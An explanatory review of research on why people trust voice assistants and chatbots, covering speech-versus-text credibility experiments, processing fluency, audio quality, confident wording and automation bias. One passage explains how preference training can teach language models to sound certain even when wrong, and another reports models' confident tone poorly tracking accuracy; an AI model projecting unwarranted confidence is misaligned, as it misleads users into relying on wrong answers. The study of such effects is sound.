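Unlike a search snippet, a smart speaker's answer is both spoken and conversational, and the conversational format might itself make people more trusting. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) separated the effects of voice and conversation by adding a third format, text that appears as if a chatbot were typing it.

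The researchers ran two experiments, in June and October 2023, with a total of 1,222 people in the UK. They preregistered both, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. Some participants watched videos of a person asking Alexa questions and Alexa answering aloud. Others watched screen recordings of ChatGPT typing out its replies, and the rest read what looked like Wikipedia pages. The information was the same in all three formats.

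The first experiment covered six topics, including the Titanic, Slovenia and appendicitis. Each passage had an accurate version and one with two to four errors, and the researchers swapped the versions between participants so every topic appeared in both. Some errors were contradictions, so people could catch them without knowing the subject. For example, one passage correctly advised making loud noises near a wolf, but gave the reason as "to avoid being noticed."

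In both experiments, people found the passages more credible when they heard Alexa than when they read the encyclopedia page. The format also changed how well they told accurate passages from inaccurate ones:

| Formats compared | Discernment in experiment 1 | Discernment in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and static page | Lower for speech (p < 0.001) | Lower for speech (p = 0.008) |
| Speech and typing text | Lower for speech (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.67) |
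| Typing text and static page | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | Lower for typing text (p = 0.03) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the formats had the same effect. Speech did worse than the static page in both experiments, which agrees with Gaiser and Utz. The effects were small to medium. In the first experiment, the interaction between format and accuracy, which tests for a change in discernment, accounted for 3 percent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.03). In the second, it accounted for 2 percent (partial eta squared = 0.02).

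Typing text did about as well as the static page in the first experiment and about as badly as speech in the second. Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and conversation both reduce discernment, and that only conversation does so with typing text. Typing text would then fall between the other two formats, and chance could push its results towards either. If they are right, part of what looks like a weakness of listening also affects people who read a chatbot's replies in silence.

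Pacing may also explain the result for the typing text. A video of text appearing word by word sets the reader's pace, much as speech does. Participants could look back at earlier words but couldn't read ahead, so the static page had an advantage unrelated to conversation. However, Anderl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Wikipedia, ChatGPT and plain text were equally credible when ChatGPT's conversational style was less obvious, which suggests that the style may matter too.

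The choice of topics may also have affected the results. The researchers dropped two of the six before the second experiment. One was the wolf passage, which people found less credible than the others. The other was about the number of bones in the human body, and people who heard it or watched it being typed had found the false version slightly more credible than the true one.

The effect doesn't seem to come from the products' reputations. In the second experiment, about half the participants got unbranded versions, such as a generic voice assistant instead of Alexa. Branding made no significant difference to credibility (p = 0.97) or to the format's effect on discernment (p = 0.86).

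Participants rated encyclopedias in general as more trustworthy than chatbots or voice assistants, yet they found the individual passages less credible on the encyclopedia page. Similarly, the driver could sincerely claim not to trust voice assistants and still believe what one said about the charging station.

### Why effort and ease don't explain it

Anderl and colleagues also asked participants about the experience of reading or listening. The table gives the averages for the first and second experiments, in that order:

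| Measure | Speech | Typing text | Static page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency (1 to 7) | 5.61, 5.45 | 5.95, 5.77 | 5.97, 5.90 |
| Mental effort (0 to 100) | 86.9, 77.5 | 85.1, 75.2 | 85.9, 72.8 |
| Social presence (1 to 7) | 3.41, 3.26 | 3.72, 3.53 | 2.49, 2.56 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 4.60, 4.32 | 4.96, 4.99 | 5.24, 4.53 |

In both experiments, people believed speech more than the static page, even though speech scored lowest on processing fluency, which is how easy a message feels to take in. People tend to treat that ease as a sign of truth, so the fluency scores would have predicted that they'd believe speech least.

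The researchers had also expected listeners to process the passages less thoroughly, but reported effort did not differ significantly between formats. This is limited evidence against their expectation, because people may not judge their own effort well, and averages of 85 or more out of 100 in the first experiment left little room for a difference.

Social presence, the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being rather than a device, fits the results better. People felt more of it with both conversational formats than with the static page, and those who felt more of it found the passages more credible.

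Anderl and colleagues used these measures in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step. Compared with the static page, the conversational formats gained credibility through social presence but lost some through lower fluency and, in the first experiment, lower enjoyment. These influences seemed to cancel each other out, and most of the format's effect remained after the researchers accounted for them.

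Compared with typing text, speech had lower fluency and enjoyment, which reduced its credibility. In the second experiment, speech had no significant overall advantage in credibility, but it did once the analysis accounted for these two disadvantages.

None of this proves that social presence causes belief, because the researchers measured social presence but did not vary it. They also measured it only once, after all the passages. The analysis predicted how credible people found the information overall, so it doesn't explain why listeners were worse at telling true from false. A better test would change one thing at a time, and the researchers suggest making the voice sound more mechanical.

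### When readers can't go back either

If listeners miss errors only because they can't go back over the words, readers who can't go back should miss just as many. Geipel and Keysar tested this as part of a series of five experiments with 1,243 people.

The researchers began with questions that contained a mistake, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The 89 participants in this experiment knew that some questions would be faulty, but they caught only 53 percent of the faulty ones when reading and 43 percent when listening. On ordinary questions, they did equally well in both formats. The older man in the smart speaker study faced a similar substitution when he asked about Joe Biden's father and heard about Joe Biden.

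The difference appeared only among people who did the listening part first. Those who read first did just as well when listening. Geipel and Keysar suggest that reading makes people think more analytically, and that this can carry over into the next task. In the later experiments, each person only read or only listened.

The fourth experiment, with 386 people, used riddles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, you overtake the runner in second place and have to say what place you are now in. The answer is second, but many people say first. Some participants read each riddle normally, and others heard it. The rest read it one phrase at a time on separate screens and couldn't go back.

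Normal readers solved 54 percent of the riddles, phrase-by-phrase readers 47 percent and listeners 37 percent. Losing the chance to reread accounts for a little under half of the gap between normal reading and listening. On easier questions without a tempting wrong answer, all three groups got between 87 and 90 percent right, so the listeners had no general trouble understanding.

Geipel and Keysar conclude that people rely more on intuition when they listen and think more analytically when they read. They found a similar pattern with Mandarin speakers in Beijing, so the effect isn't specific to English or to alphabetic writing.

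But the phrase-by-phrase readers clicked to move on, so they could stop and think after each phrase, while the listeners heard the whole riddle at the speaker's pace. In the fifth experiment, both groups could pause between the sentences of a logical argument. Readers judged 60 percent of the arguments correctly and listeners 54 percent, a difference that was significant on one statistical test (p = 0.04) and just missed significance on another (p = 0.05). The task was different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but pace may explain some of the gap that remained in the riddle experiment.

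These experiments also did not test voice assistants. Participants heard recordings of human speakers, and they were solving problems rather than judging someone else's answers. The results are most relevant to answers that sound right at first but turn out to be wrong on reflection, like the one about the car park. A plain "yes, it's open all night" contains nothing to reflect on, so a reader would be no more likely than a listener to notice that it was wrong.

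### Feelings about what people hear

Listening can also change how people weigh accurate information. In *Language modality influences risk perception*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2023) presented 984 people with the advantages and disadvantages of various technologies, in speech or in writing. Across three experiments, listeners judged the balance of risks and benefits more favourably than readers did.

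In the third experiment, listeners rated the risks of new technologies lower than readers did (5.79 against 6.37 on a nine-point scale) and the benefits higher (7.07 against 6.67). The format made no difference for nuclear energy, pesticides and genetically modified food, which participants already knew about. Listeners also had warmer feelings towards the new technologies, which partly accounted for their ratings. The effect appeared with unfamiliar technologies, and people often ask an assistant about things they don't know, such as a new medicine.

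Geipel and colleagues' results don't support the explanation that speech is easier to process, because listeners enjoyed the task less and did not find the technologies more familiar. Lower attention is a somewhat better explanation, since listeners felt less involved. But they were not consistently worse at recognising which risks and benefits the descriptions had mentioned, so they seem to have taken in the risks but given them less weight.

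A voice can make an answer more believable even when the text stays on the screen. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 US adults put set questions to a mock chatbot. Some only read its answers, while others also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Those who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate overall. They could still reread every word, so the fleeting nature of speech can't explain the higher ratings.

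The effect was stronger for health questions and weaker for questions about medications and careers. The voice did not affect how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. Because the experiment did not compare true answers with false ones, it doesn't show whether the voice made errors harder to spot. Still, the transcript that ChatGPT shows during a spoken conversation may help people check an answer but not remove the extra credibility that the voice gives it.

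### Live conversations and conflicting results

The experiments by Gaiser and Utz and by Anderl and colleagues differ from everyday use. Participants listened to recordings and did not choose the questions. They had nothing else to do, and the voice they heard was Alexa's from 2023 or earlier. Gaiser and Utz expect people to be less critical at home, where they often do something else while the speaker talks. Anderl and colleagues think the effect of conversation would be stronger if people took part in it themselves. Both predictions are reasonable, but neither experiment tested them.

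Anderl and colleagues also excluded anyone who looked up the facts during an experiment, about 7 percent of participants each time. Listeners were as likely as readers to do this. The results therefore describe people who relied on their own judgement, as a driver usually must.

Tessitore and colleagues had participants hold live conversations with ChatGPT, by text or by voice, for story-based tasks and then answer nine questions about trust. The voice users scored higher on general trust in technological systems (p = 0.019). The two groups did not differ significantly in how truthful they found ChatGPT, how much they doubted its accuracy, or how useful or easy to use it was. Tessitore and colleagues conclude that trust depends more on the quality of the system than on whether it speaks.

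The one positive result could easily be due to chance. If voice had no effect and the answers were independent, there would still be about a 37 percent chance of at least one significant difference across nine questions. The negative results are not strong evidence either, because the size of the reported difference and its p-value imply a sample of roughly 20 to 70 people, too few to detect effects as small as those in the larger experiments.

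*Trust by Interface*, by Sun, Liu and de Wit, found the opposite of what Gaiser and Utz found. People trusted health information from the same language model more as text than as speech or from an embodied agent. Sun's project page, *Trust perception in multimodal user interfaces* (2023), describes a laboratory study in which 20 people tried all three. With so few participants, the result is uncertain. Trying all three may also have made people more aware of what speech lacks, which someone who hears a single answer has less reason to think about.

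Earlier research on other media was mixed as well. Gaiser and Utz cite a 2021 experiment with messaging apps in which video was more credible than text, but audio was not. They also cite studies of online news in which people rated text more favourably than audio.

The findings may conflict partly because the researchers asked different questions. Tessitore and colleagues asked about ChatGPT and technology in general, while Gaiser and Utz asked about particular answers, some of them false. Anderl and colleagues asked both kinds of question and got opposite patterns. So people could miss more errors by ear even if they don't trust voice assistants more than text. To settle the matter for current assistants, researchers would need to plant errors in live conversations and count how many people notice them.

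Gaiser defended a doctoral thesis on the subject in March 2026. According to *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary from IWM, the German research institute where she did the work, smart speaker users like the convenience and rarely question the answers. The thesis also reports that people find the same information more credible when they hear it than when they read it, even without a source. This matches her experiments with Utz, but it comes from the same research group, so it isn't an independent replication. Gaiser proposes interactive functions to help users spot answers that might be false, but cautions that these work only if people use them instead of accepting the first answer they hear.

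## Why fluent, confident and human-sounding answers are believed

A common explanation for misplaced trust in voice assistants is that they sound so good. LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025), an article about the work of information systems researcher Anuschka Schmitt, makes the strong claim that the more lifelike the voice, the more people overestimate what the system can do. Schmitt's evidence is a review of earlier research and real products, not a new experiment. Experiments support part of the explanation, but "fluent" has several meanings, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

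"Fluent" can describe language that is grammatical and well organised, or speech that is delivered smoothly. Psychologists also use the term "processing fluency" for the listener's feeling that a message is easy to take in. A driver may struggle to make out an answer over road noise even when it is well written and the assistant reads it in a smooth voice.

### Well-formed language

A person who is guessing about a station's opening hours may ramble or trail off, so it is reasonable to take a clear, complete sentence as a sign that someone knows the answer. Such a sentence is weak evidence that a language model's answer is correct, because the model writes equally clear sentences when its facts are wrong.

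There is little direct evidence that good grammar makes people believe false answers. Fluency experiments usually change how a message looks or sounds but not its wording, and the comparisons of speech with text used the same wording in both. Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* that convoluted messages are harder to process than logical ones. Good writing could therefore raise belief by making an answer easier to follow, but this argument is indirect.

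### Smooth delivery

In conversation, hesitation often signals doubt, so an assistant that never hesitates may seem sure of its facts, even though a synthesiser can deliver a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. According to LSE, designers adjust pitch, rhythm, pacing and pauses to make voices persuasive.

A direct test of how delivery affects belief would have one voice read the same true and false answers with and without pauses, fillers such as "um" and a doubtful intonation. In the best-known experiments on sound, researchers instead lowered the quality of the recording, which left the speaker's delivery unchanged. They also used human speakers or obviously synthetic voices, not conversational voice models like GPT-Live. It isn't clear whether a more expressive voice would make people believe answers more or less, since an "um" makes an assistant sound more human but also less certain.

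### Ease of processing

Processing fluency has the most developed theory and the most evidence. *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* explains that people rely on how easy a message feels to process because this is often a good guide. For instance, a claim that contradicts what someone already knows is harder to follow, so difficulty can be a useful warning. But according to Bild and colleagues, people notice the difficulty and not where it comes from. They may blame the message for a problem with the font or the phone line.

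In 1999, Reber and Schwarz tested whether people are more likely to believe statements that are easier to read. They printed true and false statements in black or yellow on a white background. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that people judged the hard-to-read yellow statements true at about the rate expected by chance, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were. Because the experimenters chose the colours, this is causal evidence that ease of reading raises belief. A driver influenced in this way would accept more answers, both right and wrong.

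Repetition has a similar effect. People rate a statement as more true if they have met it before, possibly because it has become easier to process. A driver who asks the assistant twice might find the second "yes" more convincing, although it adds no independent evidence. *Illusory implications* also describes a rival explanation, in which people believe any idea by default when they first consider it and can reject it only afterwards. If so, repetition could raise belief even if the statement felt no easier to process.

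The effect of ease may also depend on what a person hopes to hear. In a review, Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) argue that ease makes people judge something more favourably if it supports a belief they want to hold, and less favourably if it supports an unwelcome one. A driver with a low battery wants the charging station to be open, so ease should make a "yes" more persuasive than it would make a "no".

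### The same talk with worse sound

Newman and Schwarz, in *Good Sound, Good Research* (2018), extended the theory from print to sound. They played people the same recordings of scientists in either good or poor audio quality. In the first experiment, 97 people watched two- or three-minute clips of two conference talks from YouTube, on engineering and physics. According to USC Today, viewers who had trouble hearing a talk thought it was worse, the speaker less intelligent and the research less important.

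In the second experiment described in Intagliata's *Bad Audio Can Hurt a Scientist's Credibility*, 99 people heard a radio interview about genetics. One version had normal phone quality and the other had degraded audio. Listeners found the same scientist less qualified and less convincing in the degraded version, and were less willing to share that version on social media.

Bild and colleagues found the same pattern in three experiments on court testimony, with 593 people in total. In the first, participants heard two boys describe a trip to the cinema and a visit to the doctor. One boy's recording had an echo, and the researchers had enhanced the other's. Participants rated the boy with the echo as less credible, reliable and trustworthy, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). His words were still understandable, since volunteers in a pilot test could transcribe the recordings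 accurately.

The third experiment came closer to measuring a decision. Participants read a summary of a trial and estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty, then heard a new witness and estimated again. When the audio was poor, they thought less of the witness (d = 0.55) and gave the testimony less weight in their final judgement (partial eta squared = 0.05). The effect remained when memory for the key facts was held constant, so missed or forgotten evidence does not fully explain it. In the second experiment, though, people did remember fewer of the key facts from the echoing recording (d = 0.44).

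In these designs, the same person often heard both a good recording and a bad one, and the contrast may have drawn attention to the sound. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl avoided this problem in experiments published in 2025, in which more than 5,100 people each heard a single recording. According to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*, listeners judged speakers less credible and less intelligent when the recording was tinny, whether the voice was human or a computer's. The abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *Best not to buy cheap audio gear*, adds that the researchers matched the recordings for how well people understood the words. Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved, cautioned that real decisions have higher stakes and involve more considerations than ratings in an experiment.

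Knowing about the bias may not prevent it. In *Dialing in to Digital Disruption* (2025), Brown, McLennan and colleagues told some participants about differences in audio quality, or their cause, before playing the recordings, but the bias seems to have persisted.

### Does fluency cause overtrust?

The audio experiments show that people find a speaker less credible when the sound is bad. They don't show that excellent sound gives a speaker undeserved credibility. In the radio experiment, the better version was only of normal phone quality. Most voice assistants are already clear in a quiet kitchen, and these experiments give no reason to think that improving the sound further would make people believe the answers more.

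The studies of sound quality also didn't compare true statements with false ones. Participants judged scientists, witnesses and job applicants, so the results cannot show whether clear sound makes errors harder to spot. The experiment with coloured print did include false statements, and participants were more likely to believe both true and false statements when the print was easier to read.

A general rise in belief does more harm when the assistant is wrong more often. Suppose that clearer sound leads people to accept some answers they would otherwise have rejected, and that they reject right and wrong answers equally often. If the assistant is right 95 percent of the time, 19 of every 20 extra answers they accept will be right, so the added belief mostly helps. If it is right 60 percent of the time, eight of every 20 will be wrong, and the added belief causes a lot of overreliance.

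In experiments by Anderl and colleagues, people believed speech more than a static page even though they found the speech harder to take in, so ease does not explain that result either.

Fluency therefore does not always cause overtrust. In a noisy car, processing fluency could make a correct answer less convincing because the answer is hard to hear.

### Confident wording

An answer's wording can raise belief even when the sound doesn't change. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured this by showing people how an answer began but not the answer itself. A participant might see the question "What is the capital of Kiribati?" and the words "I think it's...", then choose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

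The study used 60 of the hardest geography questions on a trivia website, so that most people would already know little about the answers. The researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. When the AI's answer opened with strong certainty, people relied on it about 65 percent of the time.

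To estimate how often such reliance would go wrong, the researchers also had three language models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, with instructions to express how certain they were. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three:

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Estimated reliance on wrong answers |
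|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |

The last column multiplies the other two. In English, for example, about 11 of every 100 strongly worded answers would be wrong, and someone who relied on two-thirds of the 100 would accept about seven errors. This is an estimate, since nobody observed people accepting those errors. The two rates come from different questions, and the calculation assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That assumption fits a driver who knows nothing about the charging station better than one who has charged there before.

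GPT-4o hedged in 59 percent of its Japanese answers, far more than in English, but bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more routinely, so the hedges may have seemed more like politeness than a warning.

An assistant can be convincing without saying "definitely". Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, and that models rarely express a level of confidence unless asked. The answer the driver received, "yes, it's open all night", is a plain one.

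### Why an assured tone is a poor guide to accuracy

If strong wording were a good guide, strongly worded answers would be wrong much less often than answers in general. The English results allow a rough comparison, with the overall error rates calculated from each model's accuracy:

| Model | All answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 11% |
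| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 38% |

GPT-4o's tone was somewhat useful, but the tone of Meta's two Llama models was almost useless. A listener who doesn't know which model is answering therefore can't know whether its tone is useful. All three models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current assistants.

A language model produces the word "definitely" the same way it produces the rest of its answer, by predicting text, so the word can appear even when the answer is wrong. Training can make the word an even less reliable sign of accuracy. Developers typically ask people which of two answers they prefer, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Someone who can't tell which answer is correct may choose the one that sounds surer. If many people do this, the model learns to sound sure even when it is wrong.

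Rathi and colleagues attribute this explanation to Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), who also suggested another. Much of the text that models learn from comes from online forums, where questions often sound confident and the replies contain hedges. A model could therefore learn to associate "I think" with text that contains the answer. Both explanations are plausible hypotheses about why earlier models were less accurate when they sounded certain, but neither comes from an experiment that changed the training.

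### Confident explanations with errors in them

The geography experiment measured reliance before people had seen any answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a confident tone also makes people less likely to notice mistakes in an explanation they can read in full.

Researchers recruited 800 people and gave each person one image, a description of a social situation, and an AI's explanation of whether the behaviour in it was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or contained an invented detail. The researchers then varied only the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions, "likely" or "suggests" in neutral ones, and "definitely" or "without doubt" in confident ones. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and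 whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) | Trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the assistant's tone was confident, and this effect was statistically significant after accounting for the type of error. But a confident tone did not significantly change agreement or trust, so asking users whether they trust an assistant could miss the effect.

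The percentages in the table seem to include the sound explanations as well as the flawed ones. They average about 46 percent, which is between the rates at which people reported errors in flawed explanations (about 58 percent) and in sound ones (15.5 percent). Part of the drop under a confident tone could therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement. But Park and colleagues found the largest drop for explanations with a missing step, which suggests that people also overlooked some real errors.

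Tone was assigned at random, so its effect is causal. The link between noticing an error and trusting the system less is only a correlation. People who noticed the error in a flawed explanation gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Missing the error may have preserved their trust, but people who already trusted the system may also have read less carefully.

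It is uncertain how far this applies to a spoken answer about a charging station, because participants were reading, and they were judging moral reasoning, where people can disagree about the right verdict. Park and colleagues leave open how voice would change the effect. It could be stronger in speech, because a listener can't go back to the word "definitely" and ask what supports it, but an experiment would be needed to confirm this.

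### Longer explanations

Longer answers may also be more convincing. Park and colleagues cite earlier research in which wordier explanations increased trust, and Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others in which people relied more on answers that came with explanations. But a longer explanation usually contains more reasons, which may deserve more trust, so a fair test of length would add words without adding reasons. Park's team checked that their changes in tone did not also change the length, so length doesn't explain their result.

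Spoken answers are usually short, so they are more likely to leave something out than to be padded. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported an error in only 39 percent of explanations with a missing step, compared with 69 percent of those with a contradiction and 66 percent of those with an invented detail. The experiment tested missing steps in an argument rather than missing facts, but if an assistant says a shop is "open all night" and leaves out "except Sundays", the omission is also hard to catch because nothing in the sentence sounds wrong or odd.

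### A synthetic voice and the word "I"

In the experiment where a synthetic voice made written answers seem more accurate, Cohn and colleagues also tested whether it matters how a system refers to itself. Some answers began "Here's what I found", and others began "Here's what the system found".

Using "I" had no overall effect on accuracy ratings. With "I", people rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky to rely on, but answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert when the topic was medication, but like someone giving a personal opinion when it was careers. A simpler possibility is that participants ignored an opening phrase they saw 20 times, and that the differences between topics are partly chance. Banning "I" would do little to prevent overreliance.

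Human-likeness itself is harder to link to trust. The voice raised the system's human-likeness score by less than one point out of 25 and did not make the system seem more trustworthy. People who gave higher human-likeness scores did find the system more trustworthy. This kind of correlation is often taken as evidence that human-likeness creates trust, but the two measures overlapped because the human-likeness questionnaire also asked how competent the system seemed.

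Pitardi and Marriott (2021) surveyed 466 people in the UK who had used voice assistants, and found that those who felt more social presence, the sense of being in someone's company, trusted their assistants more. The survey doesn't show why. The sense of company could build trust, or people who already trust an assistant could talk to it more and come to feel that it is company.

### Accent

*Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* describes two ways an accent can affect whether listeners believe a speaker. They may apply a stereotype about the group they think the speaker belongs to, or they may find the speech hard to follow and believe the speaker less as a result.

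Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) found that people were less likely to believe trivia statements from speakers with a foreign accent, but later experiments with Swiss French and Spanish listeners found no effect of accent on belief. *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments* supports the idea that difficulty understanding a speaker affects how listeners judge them. Listeners rated speakers as less competent when they were harder to understand. This correlation was about equally strong for both accents in the study, and overall ratings did not differ between the accents.

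The accent of a synthetic voice has also affected how people judge answers, but the effect was small and ease doesn't explain it well. When 199 American students heard accurate and inaccurate answers from a fictional assistant, they rated the accurate ones 12 points out of 100 higher for accuracy than the inaccurate ones in an American accent, but only 8 points higher in a British one. The British accent made them somewhat worse at telling the two apart, perhaps because they associated it with education. This difference did not appear in their ratings of how believable or authentic the answers were. Students who rarely used voice assistants also rated answers in the British accent about 4 points more accurate overall, but regular users did not.

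### Familiar voices, roles and personalities

Listeners may also prefer familiar kinds of voices. In five experiments with 3,684 people, Mohsenin and Munz (2024, *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency*) found that participants rated products less favourably when the narrator's voice was neither clearly male nor clearly female. The best explanation was that such voices were unfamiliar. An unfamiliar voice could also make people more sceptical of facts, but these experiments only tested opinions of products. If it did, people would doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

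Choi and Drumwright (2021) surveyed 256 US users and found that those who used an assistant for social interaction were more likely to see it as a friend, while those who wanted information tended to see it as technology. A friendly persona may therefore have less effect on someone asking about opening hours than on someone who talks to the assistant for company.

Sundar, Snyder and their colleagues found that a voice matching the user's own personality made misinformation less believable, according to NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests*. They had expected it to make misinformation more believable. Sundar thinks people processed the message more carefully and so noticed that it was trying to persuade them. Only 27 percent of the participants were in the unvaccinated group, and the team wants others to replicate the result before anyone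 applies it.

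## When people check an answer and when they let it pass

A wrong answer does harm only if the listener acts on it, and a listener who isn't sure can check it first. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people check a computer's advice or just follow it, in experiments on flying and medicine where a usually reliable computer gave bad advice.

### Errors of omission and commission

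Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated system didn't alert them to it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes an experiment on whether people check a computer's advice. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

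Each student faced 100 events. The aid was right about 88, stayed silent about six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
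| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, because the aid helped them with far more events than it hindered. On these figures, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming students kept treating it the same way.

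Experienced people make these errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which professional pilots received a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

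*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree. The students prescribed drugs for nine imaginary patients, and each patient's list included one medicine that would be unsafe. Correct alerts flagged that medicine, while faulty alerts missed it and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check with the built-in drug reference.

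| Alerts | Missed the unsafe prescription | Wrongly withheld the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Faulty | 78% | 64% |

The faulty alerts left students worse off than having no alerts, but the correct ones prevented most of the mistakes they made on their own. Interrupting the students or giving them more complicated cases made no significant difference to either kind of error.

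Expertise partly protects people from trusting wrong AI answers. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

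### Why a good record makes people less careful

Most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong, so it is easy to stop checking. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A driver going home in the evening with an assistant that has been right all month is in a similar position.

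Skitka's students, on average, underestimated the aid's accuracy, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. The aid was right 94 percent of the time both in announcing events and in giving instructions, while their average estimate for each was about 82 percent.

The students may have left part of the job to the computer. Those who felt the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (r = 0.66), although this correlation doesn't show which came first. Checking also took attention away from the joystick task, and mistakes in the simulator couldn't hurt anyone.

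People may follow wrong advice for reasons other than inattention. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which some people did so even after looking at all the information they needed to reject it. For example, a driver could glance at the closing time on a sign and not take it in.

Constant reminders to check may not help much. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half the participants. The word had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did working with a partner. Only training affected how many wrong instructions participants followed, and the average across all groups was still more than three out of six.

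### What carries over to a spoken answer

Errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, carry over most directly to spoken answers. For example, an assistant wrongly says that a charging station is open, and the driver goes there without checking.

Errors of omission are less obvious with an assistant because the driver asked a question and got an answer. If half the chargers at a station are broken and the assistant says only that the station is open, the driver may assume there is nothing else to mention. *When Silence Signals Safety* describes a similar risk in hospitals and pharmacies where AI screens prescriptions: when there is no alert, staff may take that as confirmation that the prescription is correct.

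*Black Box Warning*, an article about consulting language models on infectious diseases, predicts that automation bias will affect doctors who use them. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that fluent, confident language could make the bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to spoken answers in the car. Skitka's students could check with a glance at gauges on the same screen, which they knew were correct. A driver has to find another source, which takes longer and may also be wrong. Ignoring the gauges was clearly a mistake, but a driver who accepts a spoken answer without checking may be making a sensible choice.

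### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a check would save on average with what it costs. The check is worth making when:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of the check

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant is wrong about the charging station, and that a wrong answer would add a 15-minute detour. The expected delay from not checking is 10 percent of 15 minutes, or 90 seconds. A 20-second search before leaving the desk is therefore worthwhile, because it saves 70 seconds on average. If the driver is already on the road and would have to stop for five minutes to look it up, it makes more sense to drive on.

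The result changes with the numbers:

| Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | 20-second search | 5-minute stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 minutes | 9 seconds | Not worth it | Not worth it |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 90 seconds | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 40% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | Worth it | Worth it |
| 10% | 3 hours | 18 minutes | Worth it | Worth it |

If a wrong answer would mean a 15-minute detour, the search saves time on average when the chance of error is above about 2 percent, and the stop does so only when it is above 33 percent. The driver in the last row should stop and check, because after a wrong answer the battery would not reach another station and the driver would have to wait three hours for help.

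The rule assumes the driver knows the chance of error. In practice nobody does, because it varies with the product and the question. A driver who estimates it at 1 percent when it is 10 percent will skip the 20-second search and think this is reasonable.

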